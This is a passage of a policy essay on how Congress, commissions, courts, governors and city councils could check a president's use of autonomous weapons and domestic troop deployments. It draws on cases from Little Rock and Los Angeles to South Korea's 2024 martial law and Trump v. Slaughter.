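Splitting the power to appoint members would make that last method harder. Party leaders in Congress could each recommend a member, or the chief justice could choose some, as he does for the surveillance court. The US Constitution limits who may appoint officials with binding power, so the president would probably still have to nominate an American commission's members and the Senate would have to confirm them.

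The length of terms determines how quickly one president can fill the board. With five members on staggered six-year terms, as on the privacy board, a president would fill three or four seats in a single four-year term. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, a president would fill only two seats and would need a second term to reach a majority. But a commissioner who joined in 2027 might know little about the weapons of 2036.

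Fixed terms protect members only if the president cannot fire them, and after *Slaughter* Congress may be unable to guarantee that. The rules on quorums and votes therefore matter more. If three members make a quorum and a majority of those present can decide, two people can approve a weapon. Requiring three votes in favor, however many members attend, would be safer. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers, had only two members for more than two years. They decided almost 600 cases before the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they had lacked the authority.

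The commission's budget could be a fixed share of spending on autonomous weapons, so that it would grow with the commission's workload. The House defense bill would give the Pentagon's drone office $1 billion. One percent of that is $10 million a year, enough for about 50 specialists at $200,000 each. Congress could still cut the money, but it would have to change the formula openly.

Access should mean that commission staff can enter a base unannounced and copy logs directly from the weapons. The privacy board had a right to agencies' records, but if an agency refused, the board's main remedy was to complain to the agency's head. The Atomic Energy Commission had stronger access in one respect, because rules Truman approved in 1952 let it inspect weapons in military hands for any purpose it thought necessary.

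### What happens when three seats are empty

Suppose the president asks a five-member commission to let 300 armed drones patrol a strait for 90 days. Two members support the request and three oppose it. Before they vote, the president fires the three opponents and nominates no replacements. Whether the commission can still approve the request depends on how Congress wrote the approval rule.

| Rule | Before the firings | After the firings |
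|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to approve | Drones stay grounded | Drones stay grounded |
| Majority of members present, no quorum | Drones stay grounded | Drones launch by two votes to none |
| Approved after 30 days unless three members object | Drones stay grounded | Drones launch on day 31 |

Under the second and third rules, the president can avoid the commission's check by emptying its seats, and then has no reason to fill them again. The 30-day rule is especially weak because the two remaining members could not block the patrol even if they changed their minds.

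If approval takes three votes, firing the opponents gains the president nothing until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. That protects the commission fairly well even if the president can legally fire its members at will. But the same rule lets the Senate impose a ban by doing nothing. A majority leader who disliked the drones could leave the nominees waiting for years, and no senator would have to vote on the patrol. Vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, without a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

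The ban would also cover weapons that nobody on the commission had opposed, such as a new system for defending a base. Congress could soften this by letting earlier approvals run until they expire and by confirming a few alternates in advance to fill empty seats. The president might fire the alternates too, but three votes would still be required, so firing them would only prolong the ban on his drones.

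## Approving police robots and troops used at home

A president who sent armed machines into an American city would face laws that don't apply to a patrol abroad. Federal law generally keeps the regular military out of policing. The National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers, normally answers to state governors, whom the president cannot fire. Police departments mostly answer to cities and counties, some of which already vote on police robots.

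### Who commands troops inside the United States

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the regular military for policing, but apparently no court has ever convicted anyone under it. The largest exception to the ban is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops when a state asks for them. He can also send them against a state's wishes if he judges that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if the state fails to protect people's constitutional rights. President Eisenhower did so in 1957 so that nine Black students could attend a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had used the state's National Guard to keep them out.

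*Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023), by two lawyers at the Brennan Center for Justice, calls the act's criteria vague and archaic. The president alone decides whether a situation meets them, and the act does not limit what troops may do once they arrive.

The earliest version of the law did split this decision. In 1792 Congress let the president call out state militias against people obstructing the law, but only after a federal judge notified him that the courts and marshals could not stop them. The militia could then serve until 30 days after Congress next met. In August 1794 Supreme Court justice James Wilson sent President Washington such a notice, and Washington sent militia against Pennsylvanians violently resisting a whiskey tax. Congress dropped the judge's role in 1795.

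Governors are now the main check from outside the federal government. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes an arrangement under Title 32 of the federal code in which the National Guard carries out federal missions with federal money but stays under its governor's command. A governor can refuse such a mission, but not one under Title 10, where the president takes command.

Governors tend to use their veto along party lines. Tennessee's governor agreed to a Guard deployment in Memphis in 2025, while California, Oregon and Illinois sued to stop deployments in their cities. Willing governors can also send their troops elsewhere, and in June 2020 several sent Guard units to Washington, D.C., over the mayor's objections. According to Protect Democracy's *How to reform domestic deployment authorities*, the House has three times passed an amendment to restore the earlier practice, but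 it has never become law.

Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president commands its National Guard directly. Troops were still patrolling the city in November 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved sending 60 vehicles, including Humvees and marked police cars (Parks, 2026, *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats*).

### The rulings on Los Angeles and Chicago

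In June 2025, after protests over immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard against the governor's wishes. He also sent 700 Marines. He relied on a little-used statute, 10 U.S.C. 12406, instead of the Insurrection Act. The statute lets a president federalize the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

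A trial judge ruled on 12 June that Trump had acted illegally. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ruling the same day and a week later let the troops stay while the case continued. According to the court's summary of that decision in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), neither the statute nor the political question doctrine, which keeps judges out of many disputes over war, prevents courts from reviewing such a presidential order. But judges ask only whether the president made a "colorable assessment" of the facts and law, within a range of honest judgment, so an order based on a reasonable mistake can stand.

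Illinois did better in court. On 4 October Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, and the next day he federalized Texas Guard members to send to Chicago. A trial judge barred the deployment within days, and the appeals court left the ban in place. The Supreme Court refused to lift it on 23 December.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depends on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the term meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but the Court concluded that it probably means the regular military. On that reading, a president can use this part of the statute only where the military could lawfully enforce the law but would be unable to. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to enforce the law, so he first needs a legal exception to it.

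The government cited the president's inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings as its legal authority. But it had long argued that such protection does not count as "executing the laws" under the Posse Comitatus Act. The justices found it hard to see how the same work could count as executing the laws under section 12406. Their ruling was preliminary, and they did not decide whether courts can review a president's factual findings.

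Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought the Court had gone too far. He imagined a mob gathering to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and no regular troops close enough to help. On the majority's reading, he wrote, a president presumably could not federalize the Guard under this part of the statute even then. He also expected the ruling to lead presidents to use regular troops instead. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument that Illinois had given up.

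Trump withdrew the Guard from these cities after the decision but promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form," according to Just Security. On 23 October 2026, more than 16 months after troops arrived in Los Angeles, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an injunction against the deployment there, Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reported. The judges found that the claim of a "rebellion" in the city fell outside the range of honest judgment, according to a press release from the governor's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026).

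The results in Los Angeles and Chicago differed largely because the Guard deployment in Los Angeles continued during the appeals. In Chicago the first judge's order stayed in force, so the government had to win before it could deploy the Guard. A law that kept armed machines off the streets until the case was decided would make the Chicago outcome the normal one.

Law professors disagree about how much the October ruling constrains presidents. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomed it for confirming that judges can review such orders and owe the president only limited deference. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, agreed with the result but noted that the judges called their approach "highly deferential". He argues that the history of these laws supports less deference, and worries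 that judges will apply the same standard to the Insurrection Act, whose terms are much looser.

No president appears to have invoked the Insurrection Act since the Los Angeles riots of 1992. Trump came close in January 2026, during protests in Minneapolis after an immigration officer fatally shot a woman. The Pentagon told about 1,500 soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division to prepare to deploy (PBS, *Army puts 1,500 soldiers on standby for possible Minnesota deployment*, 2026). Trump then said he saw no reason to use the act "right now" (Brook and Karnowski, *Trump doesn’t think there’s any reason ‘right now’ to use Insurrection Act*, 2026). In November, Braver still described its use as a future possibility.

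### Ending a deployment after seven days

In June 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal and 19 other senators introduced the *Insurrection Act of 2025*. Three of them, Gillibrand, Slotkin and Coons, later wrote bills on autonomous weapons. Under the Insurrection Act bill, the president could send troops after issuing a proclamation and a report to Congress, but his authority would end after seven days unless Congress approved the deployment by joint resolution. Each approval would last 14 days. A governor who had asked for the troops could end the deployment by withdrawing the request. Individuals and state or local governments could also sue over misuse, according to Sen. Blumenthal's office in *Blumenthal, Padilla, and Schiff Introduce Legislation to Limit Unchecked Presidential Authority*.

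The expedited procedures are better than those in Gillibrand's weapons bill because they cover both chambers, but they leave little time. A House committee could hold the resolution for three days, and members could force it to the floor from the third legislative day after that. The earliest forced vote would come around day six, and a weekend could push it past the deadline, in which case the troops would have to stop.

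An escape clause would let the president continue without a vote if the facts had changed materially and he issued a new proclamation. Protests change from day to day, so a president could probably cite some change, though a judge could still reject a flimsy claim.

Little Rock raises a stronger objection. Soldiers guarded the students for the whole school year, so under this bill both houses would have needed to approve the deployment about 17 times. Congress was not in session that autumn, and southern segregationists held many of its most powerful posts. A rule that sends troops home when Congress does nothing can also leave the people they are protecting without protection.

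Reader Supported News' *Trump Is Not the Only Reason to Fix This Uniquely Dangerous Law* favors a limit of weeks instead of months. It argues that a threat serious enough to justify troops should also persuade a majority of Congress, and that presidential abuse is a worse danger than gridlock. This seems right for most riots, because local police and the Guard under its governor would remain if federal troops left, but wrong for cases like Little Rock, where the state itself was resisting integration. Congress could set a longer limit for civil rights deployments, although a president would then have a reason to describe other deployments as civil rights enforcement.

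Congress has not adopted any of these limits. In October 2025 the Senate voted 46 to 52 against requiring congressional authorization after 30 days for troops supporting police. It also voted 47 to 50 against requiring a governor's approval, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal* (2025). Rep. Omar's proposed *CIVIL Act* would set a 14-day limit and delete the words "the President considers" from the Insurrection Act so that courts could review the decision. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (2026), McCord proposed replacing the existing laws with a single modern statute that includes judicial review.

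Most of these proposals concern military personnel, which leaves a gap for machines. Suppose 300 armed robots replaced the 300 Guard members whom Trump called up in Illinois. If the Army operated them, the Posse Comitatus Act would apply, since it covers any part of the Army. If the Department of Homeland Security owned and operated them, neither that act nor section 12406 would apply, and the governor would have no troops to withhold.

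Existing law also lets the Pentagon lend equipment to police. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have limited such loans, along with training and technical help, to 30 days unless Congress approved more time by joint resolution. Of these texts, the amendment comes closest to covering a borrowed fleet of drones.

### California's rule for police equipment

California has set stricter approval rules for its police than Congress has for soldiers. Under a 2021 law, AB 481, a police department or sheriff needs approval from an elected body, usually the city council or county board, before it buys, borrows or uses military equipment. The department must publish a policy for each type of equipment at least 30 days before a public hearing. The elected body may approve it only if no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety and the policy protects the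 public's welfare and rights. It reviews the policy every year and can withdraw approval.

The law also covered equipment that departments already owned. Departments had to start seeking approval by May 2022 and could keep using the equipment while they waited, but they had to stop if their council had not approved a policy within 180 days.

AB 481 handles software updates better than most of the proposals for the military. A police department needs a new council vote to use equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person" that the council has not approved. If a council approved a robot to carry a camera, police could not add a gun or let it pick targets without another vote.

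However, a department could argue that a robot that steers itself is not covered, because the list of military equipment refers to "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles. A council can close this gap by adding any other equipment it thinks needs oversight.

### San Francisco votes on lethal robots

AB 481 led to the best-known American vote on police robots. San Francisco's police had 17 remote-controlled ground robots, about a dozen of them working, which they used to inspect bombs and look into dangerous places. None carried weapons. When the department wrote its policy in 2022, Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a line that barred the use of robots to apply force against anyone. The police replaced it with wording that allowed deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was adequate.

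The police had in mind a precedent from 2016, when officers in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. It would be hard to say they should have sent more officers after him instead.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to approve the policy on lethal police robots, with an amendment that left the decision to use them this way to a few senior commanders. But a city ordinance needs two votes, normally a week apart. Protesters gathered at City Hall, news of "killer robots" spread around the world, and several supervisors changed their minds. On 6 December the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

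The second vote changed the outcome, since a single vote would have made the policy law before most residents had heard of it. A legislature could also require two votes for approvals that are not urgent, such as fielding a new weapon. The police supplied most of the limits on deadly force that the supervisors first accepted, much as a German government writes the limits in its own mandates. These robots had human operators, so the board never had to decide whether a machine should choose whom to kill.

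### How often councils refuse

Some local councils also vote on surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, adopted the first ordinance requiring such votes in 2016, and roughly two dozen cities and counties have followed, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco. A department typically has to publish a report on what a technology does and how it affects privacy, along with a policy for its use. The council then votes, and the department reports each year on how it used the technology.

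No one seems to have published a full count of refusals, but in the best-known cases councils have mostly given approval. In 2023, San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras with license-plate readers although the city's privacy board had opposed them. The Los Angeles council took months to decide on a police charity's offer to donate a robot dog worth about $278,000, then accepted it by eight votes to four and required quarterly reports.

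A count would also miss plans that never reach a vote. In 2022, while working on their AB 481 policy, Oakland police discussed mounting a shotgun on a robot, and they dropped the idea after reporters wrote about it. This kind of evidence is missing for the Bundestag. It exists for cities because police departments have to write down and publish their plans, a requirement that seems almost as valuable as the vote.

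Voters can weaken these rules too. In March 2024 San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors. The police can then continue unless the board votes to stop them, whereas before they needed its approval first. Crime was the main argument for the measure, and the board's slowness in approving ordinary cameras probably helped its supporters.

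### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly had to vote on ending martial law with soldiers in the building, whereas city councils vote in calm conditions while the police wait for their decision. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law alone, but he must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members asks him to, so 151 of the 300 members had to reach the chamber that night.

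President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law shortly before 10:30 p.m., accusing the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralyzing the government and siding with North Korea. Around the same time, police began closing the Assembly's gates. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police let members in for about half an hour, then shut the gates again. Other members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik.

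Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled operations at the command that defends the capital, delayed helicopters carrying special forces for about 40 minutes. He withheld clearance to enter the restricted airspace over Seoul because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. The troops landed shortly before midnight, much later than planned.

Soldiers broke windows and entered the Assembly's main building at about 12:30 a.m. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon was telephoning commanders at the time and telling them to get the Assembly members out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose unit received such an order, testified that he told his reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Other officers, sent to seize election offices, stopped to eat noodles at convenience stores.

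Shortly after 1 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party voting in favor. The soldiers in the building began to leave soon afterwards, but Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until almost 4:30 a.m.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. The court found that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a trial court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years.

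### If the troops had been machines

According to Forethought, the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. In 2024, no army had machines that could have cleared a crowded parliament on their own. But if Yoon had commanded such machines and they had obeyed him, several steps would probably have gone differently.

Removing the helicopters' delay would have mattered most. Without the colonel's refusals, they could have landed a little after 11 p.m., nearly two hours before the vote, when many members were still trying to get in. Cameras and drones along the fence could have found the members who climbed it, and machines at the gates would have kept them closed during the half hour when they were in fact open. The Assembly might then have fallen short of the 151 members it needed.

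The barricades would have slowed robots too, since furniture blocks robots about as well as it blocks soldiers. But the soldiers also had to worry about hurting staff in front of live cameras and about going to prison, and neither would have deterred robots. The order to drag members out would also not have needed a colonel to pass it on.

If Yoon had sent machines that took orders only from him, even a successful vote might not have ended the operation. The soldiers started leaving more than three hours before he gave in, but the machines would have stayed. The Assembly would have had a valid resolution and no way to enforce it against the force occupying its building.

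One objection is that soldiers are a poor standard for judging machines. In 1980 South Korean paratroopers obeyed orders in Gwangju and killed well over a hundred people during protests against military rule. The memory of Gwangju probably helps explain why officers hesitated to enforce martial law in 2024. Machines built to stop whenever the National Assembly voted against martial law would have been more reliable than the troops of 1980, but that safeguard works only if the members can vote.

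Requiring the legislature's approval in advance would have served South Korea better than giving it the power to stop a deployment. Yoon's party held 108 of the 300 seats, so he would have needed 43 more votes for a majority to approve using the force. Keeping members out of the chamber would not have helped him, at least if the machines could not move without a recorded vote.

Blumenthal's bill comes close to this, because troops must stop after seven days if Congress does nothing. But if an insurrection or other disorder leaves Congress "physically unable to convene", the seven days begin only when it meets again. The drafters were presumably thinking of a mob at the Capitol, as in January 2021. But a president could surround the building with machines and blame the disorder he had sent them to suppress for keeping Congress from meeting, and the deadline might never arrive. It would be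 safer to let the seven days run regardless and allow members to vote elsewhere.

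## How far Congress may share the president's military command

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when the legislature asks, but the U.S. Constitution has no similar rule about military force. It divides power over the armed forces between Congress and the president without a clear boundary, so a president could challenge almost any form of split command as an intrusion on his authority.

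Article II makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy" and of state militias called into federal service. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, call out the militia, and make rules for the "Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces." In 1787 the drafters changed Congress's power from "make war" to "declare war," and James Madison explained that this left the president free to repel sudden attacks.

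In 1850 the Supreme Court described the president's job as directing the forces "placed by law at his command". The Justice Department quotes this phrase to show how much a president may do alone. But Congress writes the law that places forces at his command, so the phrase also suggests that he has no claim to a weapon Congress has refused him.

### Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, six justices to three ruled that he had no such power. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes in 1947 and had decided against it. Judges now rely mostly on a concurring opinion by Robert Jackson, who had earlier been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson wrote that a president's power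 depends on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its maximum.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where Congress's silence may in practice let him go ahead.
- If the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies it to Congress.

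Suppose a president wants to send 300 armed drones that choose their own targets to patrol a strait. No statute specifically forbids that today, and the executive can rewrite the Pentagon's directive, so he would probably be in the twilight zone, where Congress has neither granted nor denied him the power. If Congress enacted Gillibrand's ban, S.4656, and then approved the drones, his authority would be at its maximum. If he sent them without that approval, his lawyers would have to argue that Congress cannot deny the commander-in-chief a weapon.

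In his opinion, Jackson thought Congress's power to make rules for the forces might "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions." He also wanted to give presidents the widest latitude in commanding force "when turned against the outside world", but no such indulgence when they turned it inward against a labor dispute. So Congress would have a stronger constitutional case for banning armed robots from American streets than from a strait overseas.

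Congress might not need to pass a ban. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who also ruled against Truman, treated the legislative history of the 1947 law as equivalent to a written ban. He thought that spelling it out in the statute would have been "almost offensive gaucherie", as Anderson notes. On that view, if a president asked Congress to approve his drones, lost the vote and sent them anyway, his power could be at its lowest ebb even without S.4656. Relying on this would be risky, since members vote no for many reasons and a later court might require a statute.

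### When Congress won and when the president won

*Little v. Barreme* (1804) is probably the closest the Supreme Court has come to judging a limit on a way of fighting. During an undeclared naval war between the United States and France, Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a ship leaving a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing. But Congress had specified which ships the navy could take, and Marshall read that as ruling out the others. He admitted that he had first wanted to excuse Little for obeying orders. Little had to pay damages, which Congress later reimbursed.

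*April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites Marshall's remark in the same case as a sign that the president has some authority to deploy force. That reading is fair, but Marshall described a power that a president may have until Congress legislates, as it would by passing S.4656.

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 against the military commission that President George W. Bush had created to try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver. The Court held that the commission broke the rules Congress had set for military trials. The majority wrote that whatever power the president had on his own, he "may not disregard limitations" that Congress had properly imposed. Congress authorized new commissions within months, at Bush's request. But the case concerned the trial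 of a prisoner, and judges are more comfortable ruling on trials than on battlefield decisions.

The president won in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a later round of the Jerusalem passport dispute. Congress had told the State Department to list Israel as the birthplace of Jerusalem-born citizens who asked for it, and two presidents had refused. The Court accepted that defying the statute put the president's power at its lowest ebb, but held that only the president can recognize foreign governments. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

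*Zivotofsky* shows that a president can violate a statute and win in court, but its reasoning doesn't apply easily to weapons. The Constitution gives Congress several powers over what the military owns and how it behaves, but no express power to recognize governments. This difference is probably the best reason to expect a weapons ban to survive a president's challenge.

### The executive's test for using force alone

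When presidents start a military operation, they usually argue that it is too small to need authorization by statute. They seldom claim a right to defy a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel asks whether the operation serves sufficiently important national interests, and whether its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of war in the constitutional sense. If both answers are yes, the office advises that the president can go ahead without Congress.

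In April 2018 the United States fired 105 missiles at three Syrian chemical weapons sites after a gas attack killed dozens of civilians. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found that the strikes served three national interests: regional stability, preventing a worse humanitarian disaster and deterring the use of chemical weapons. The office defines a war in the constitutional sense as a prolonged and substantial engagement, typically one that exposes American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. The strikes took several hours, well short of that definition.

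The office relies heavily on history. It cites a count of at least 125 occasions on which presidents used the military without express authorization, and infers that Congress has accepted the practice. Jack Goldsmith, who once ran the office, doubts that this inference holds beyond basic self-defense, such as answering an attack or protecting Americans abroad. In Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* he considers the scholar Curtis Bradley's view that practice also supports short operations without many ground troops, but seriously doubts that this view could cover the strikes on Iran.

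The test has also become easier to pass. In December 2025 the office cleared an operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It had previously accepted ground troops in Haiti partly because no bombardment came first, and air strikes on Libya partly because no invasion would follow. The Venezuelan plan included both air strikes and ground troops, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* points out. In its memo, the office reasoned that even losing the entire strike force was unlikely to amount to the casualties of a war, and compared the risk with 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. The office left the final judgment to the president.

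Autonomous weapons would weaken the test further. A 90-day patrol by 300 drones would put no American ground troops or aircrews in danger. The lawyers could still ask whether the patrol might lead to a larger war, but they would have to rely on predictions from the officials who want the patrol.

The executive branch claims this power only "insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it", although Anderson notes that it has sometimes suggested that even such restrictions may not apply in national self-defense. A statute that restricts autonomous weapons by name would be a specific restriction, so showing that an operation was small would not be enough to justify it. Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* drafts a joint resolution that would establish when force against Iran needs authorization, though the president could veto it.

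Outsiders often can't check how the lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) applied the test. In *Letter to OLC* (Office of Sen. Kelly, 2026), senators asked the administration to publish any opinion that justified the Iran war without congressional authorization. The rest of the executive branch treats OLC's advice as binding, so its reading of the Constitution usually prevails when no court will hear a case.

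### Is there a core of command that Congress cannot touch?

Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel went much further in *President's Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists*, which claimed that the president had "plenary authority" to use force in response and that no statute could limit his decisions about the amount, method or timing of that force. The choice between a piloted aircraft and an autonomous one is a choice of method, so on this theory S.4656 would not bind a president who was fighting terrorists.

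In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may pass any law essential to fighting a war except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." Most people would agree that Congress should not order a general to attack a particular hill. It is less clear whether Chase's exception also covers a rule that applies to every battle, such as a ban on poison gas.

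In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), David Barron and Martin Lederman found little sign that the founders expected presidents to override statutes on how to fight, and few presidents who claimed that right before the middle of the twentieth century. In 1940, for example, Congress passed a draft law that barred conscripts from serving outside the Western Hemisphere and American possessions. Franklin Roosevelt thought Nazi Germany was a grave threat, but he worked within the law, and the first troops he sent to Iceland in 1941 were Marines, who were volunteers rather than conscripts.

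A speaker at an event described in Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* cited the study to show how rarely presidents have acted against statutes in this area. Presidents may have accepted Congress's right to bind them, or Congress may seldom have tried to bind them on anything they cared about. Roosevelt's example supports the first explanation, since the draft law was a real nuisance to him.

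Barron and Lederman do accept that Congress cannot remove the president from the top of the chain of command. Congress tried something close to that in 1867, during its fight with President Andrew Johnson over how to treat the defeated South. A new law required him to issue military orders through the general of the army, Ulysses S. Grant, and forbade him to remove Grant without the Senate's approval. Johnson signed it under protest because it was part of the army's funding bill, and Congress later repealed the rule. A ban on a weapon is different, because the president still commands everything the law lets him use and needs no officer's agreement to his orders.

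In a letter, Senator Richard Durbin asked the attorney general to withdraw old opinions, objecting that those from 2001 and 2002 contradicted the office's own doctrine that a real war needs Congress's approval. But the idea that Congress cannot touch some core presidential powers persists. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot be prosecuted for using powers that belong to him alone. The Court did not settle which military orders that covers, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling would protect a president who ordered Navy commandos to kill a rival. Congress would be safer penalizing the officials and contractors who field a banned weapon, as O'Keefe proposes, although the president could pardon them for federal crimes.

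### What *Trump v. Slaughter* did to commissions

Another argument against split command comes from unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to "a President" and to nobody else. That control is mostly the power to fire people. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster in Oregon without the Senate's consent, despite a statute that required it.

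Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed commissioners to be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the commission's work was mainly legislative and judicial. Congress went on to protect the members of dozens of agencies in the same way.

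The Supreme Court ended the exception on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it upheld, by six votes to three, President Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the same commission, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises his power.

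Supporters of a commission that approves drone missions could argue that it would restrain the government without regulating any private person. That probably wouldn't persuade the justices in the majority, because deciding whether to use military force looks more like the president's work than policing gasoline sales does.

The opinion's historical argument is worse for such a commission than its rule about firing. Roberts wrote that the framers had seen firsthand the flaws of the state governorships of the 1780s, when most governors could act only with a council's consent. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning against giving executive power to one man and then subjecting him to the "control and co-operation of others". A commission that can refuse a mission closely resembles those councils, so a court could strike down its veto as well as its members' job protection.

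*Slaughter* leaves room for some independent agencies. Roberts wrote that Congress may set them up to help it with its own work, so a body that tested weapons and reported to Congress could probably keep its protection from removal by the president. O'Keefe's proposed research office would fit that description. LeBlanc and Felten, the fired members of the privacy board, may find out how far the principle goes, since their board could investigate and advise but not give orders.

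On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of a "distinct historical tradition" that goes back to the first national banks. Defenders of a weapons commission would struggle to show a similar tradition, because the Atomic Energy Commission dates only from 1946 and the president could order it to hand over the bombs.

Congress can also still write rules about how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests quorum and supermajority requirements, which could prevent a board balanced between the parties from acting without a minority-party member. It warns that such rules could slow or stop an agency's work. The report is about ordinary regulators, though, and if a rule blocked a military mission, the president could also object as commander-in-chief.

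### Ranking the designs by legal risk

These designs are ordered from most to least likely to survive a legal challenge. The order is a judgment, because no court has ruled on any of them for autonomous weapons.

| Design | The president's best objection | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a weapon | It could disarm troops under sudden attack | Low |
| Approval by joint resolution | Congress would be choosing missions as well as weapons | Low for weapons, higher for missions |
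| Funding condition | Congress cannot use money to take over command | Low to moderate |
| Court warrant | Judges would be making military decisions | Moderate at home, high abroad |
| Commission's veto over a mission | Appointed officials would overrule the president | High |
| Legislator in the chain of command | Members of Congress cannot carry out the laws | Very high |

A ban is the safest option constitutionally because it uses the powers that Article I spells out. Congress has also banned work on a weapon before. In 1993 it barred research that could lead to a new low-yield nuclear weapon. It repealed that ban in 2003 but still required specific authorization for engineering work on such a weapon, and in 2018 the first Trump administration got authorization for a low-yield submarine warhead. S.4656 is most open to constitutional challenge in an emergency, because it has no exception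 for using a banned weapon against a sudden attack. Adding a narrow exception would remove the president's strongest argument against the bill.

Requiring approval by joint resolution is legally a ban that Congress can lift. The resolution goes to the president, so it avoids the problem in *Chadha*. The requirement is a little riskier because S.4656 makes Congress name the "authorized mission set", and a president could argue that this amounts to running the campaign. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Little v. Barreme*, where it enforced limits that Congress had set during a conflict on which ships the navy could stop.

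Congress takes almost no legal risk if it refuses to buy the drones. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's 2018 opinion treats the need for appropriations as a check on presidents. Conditions on funding are riskier if they limit the president's command. In 1996 the office advised that Congress could not use a spending ban to stop President Clinton from putting American troops under United Nations commanders. In the 2014 exchange of Taliban detainees for a captured soldier, Pentagon lawyers argued that obeying the rule requiring notice to Congress would have interfered with the president's duty to protect the soldier. A funding condition should therefore restrict the weapon and where it operates, not the president's choice of officers.

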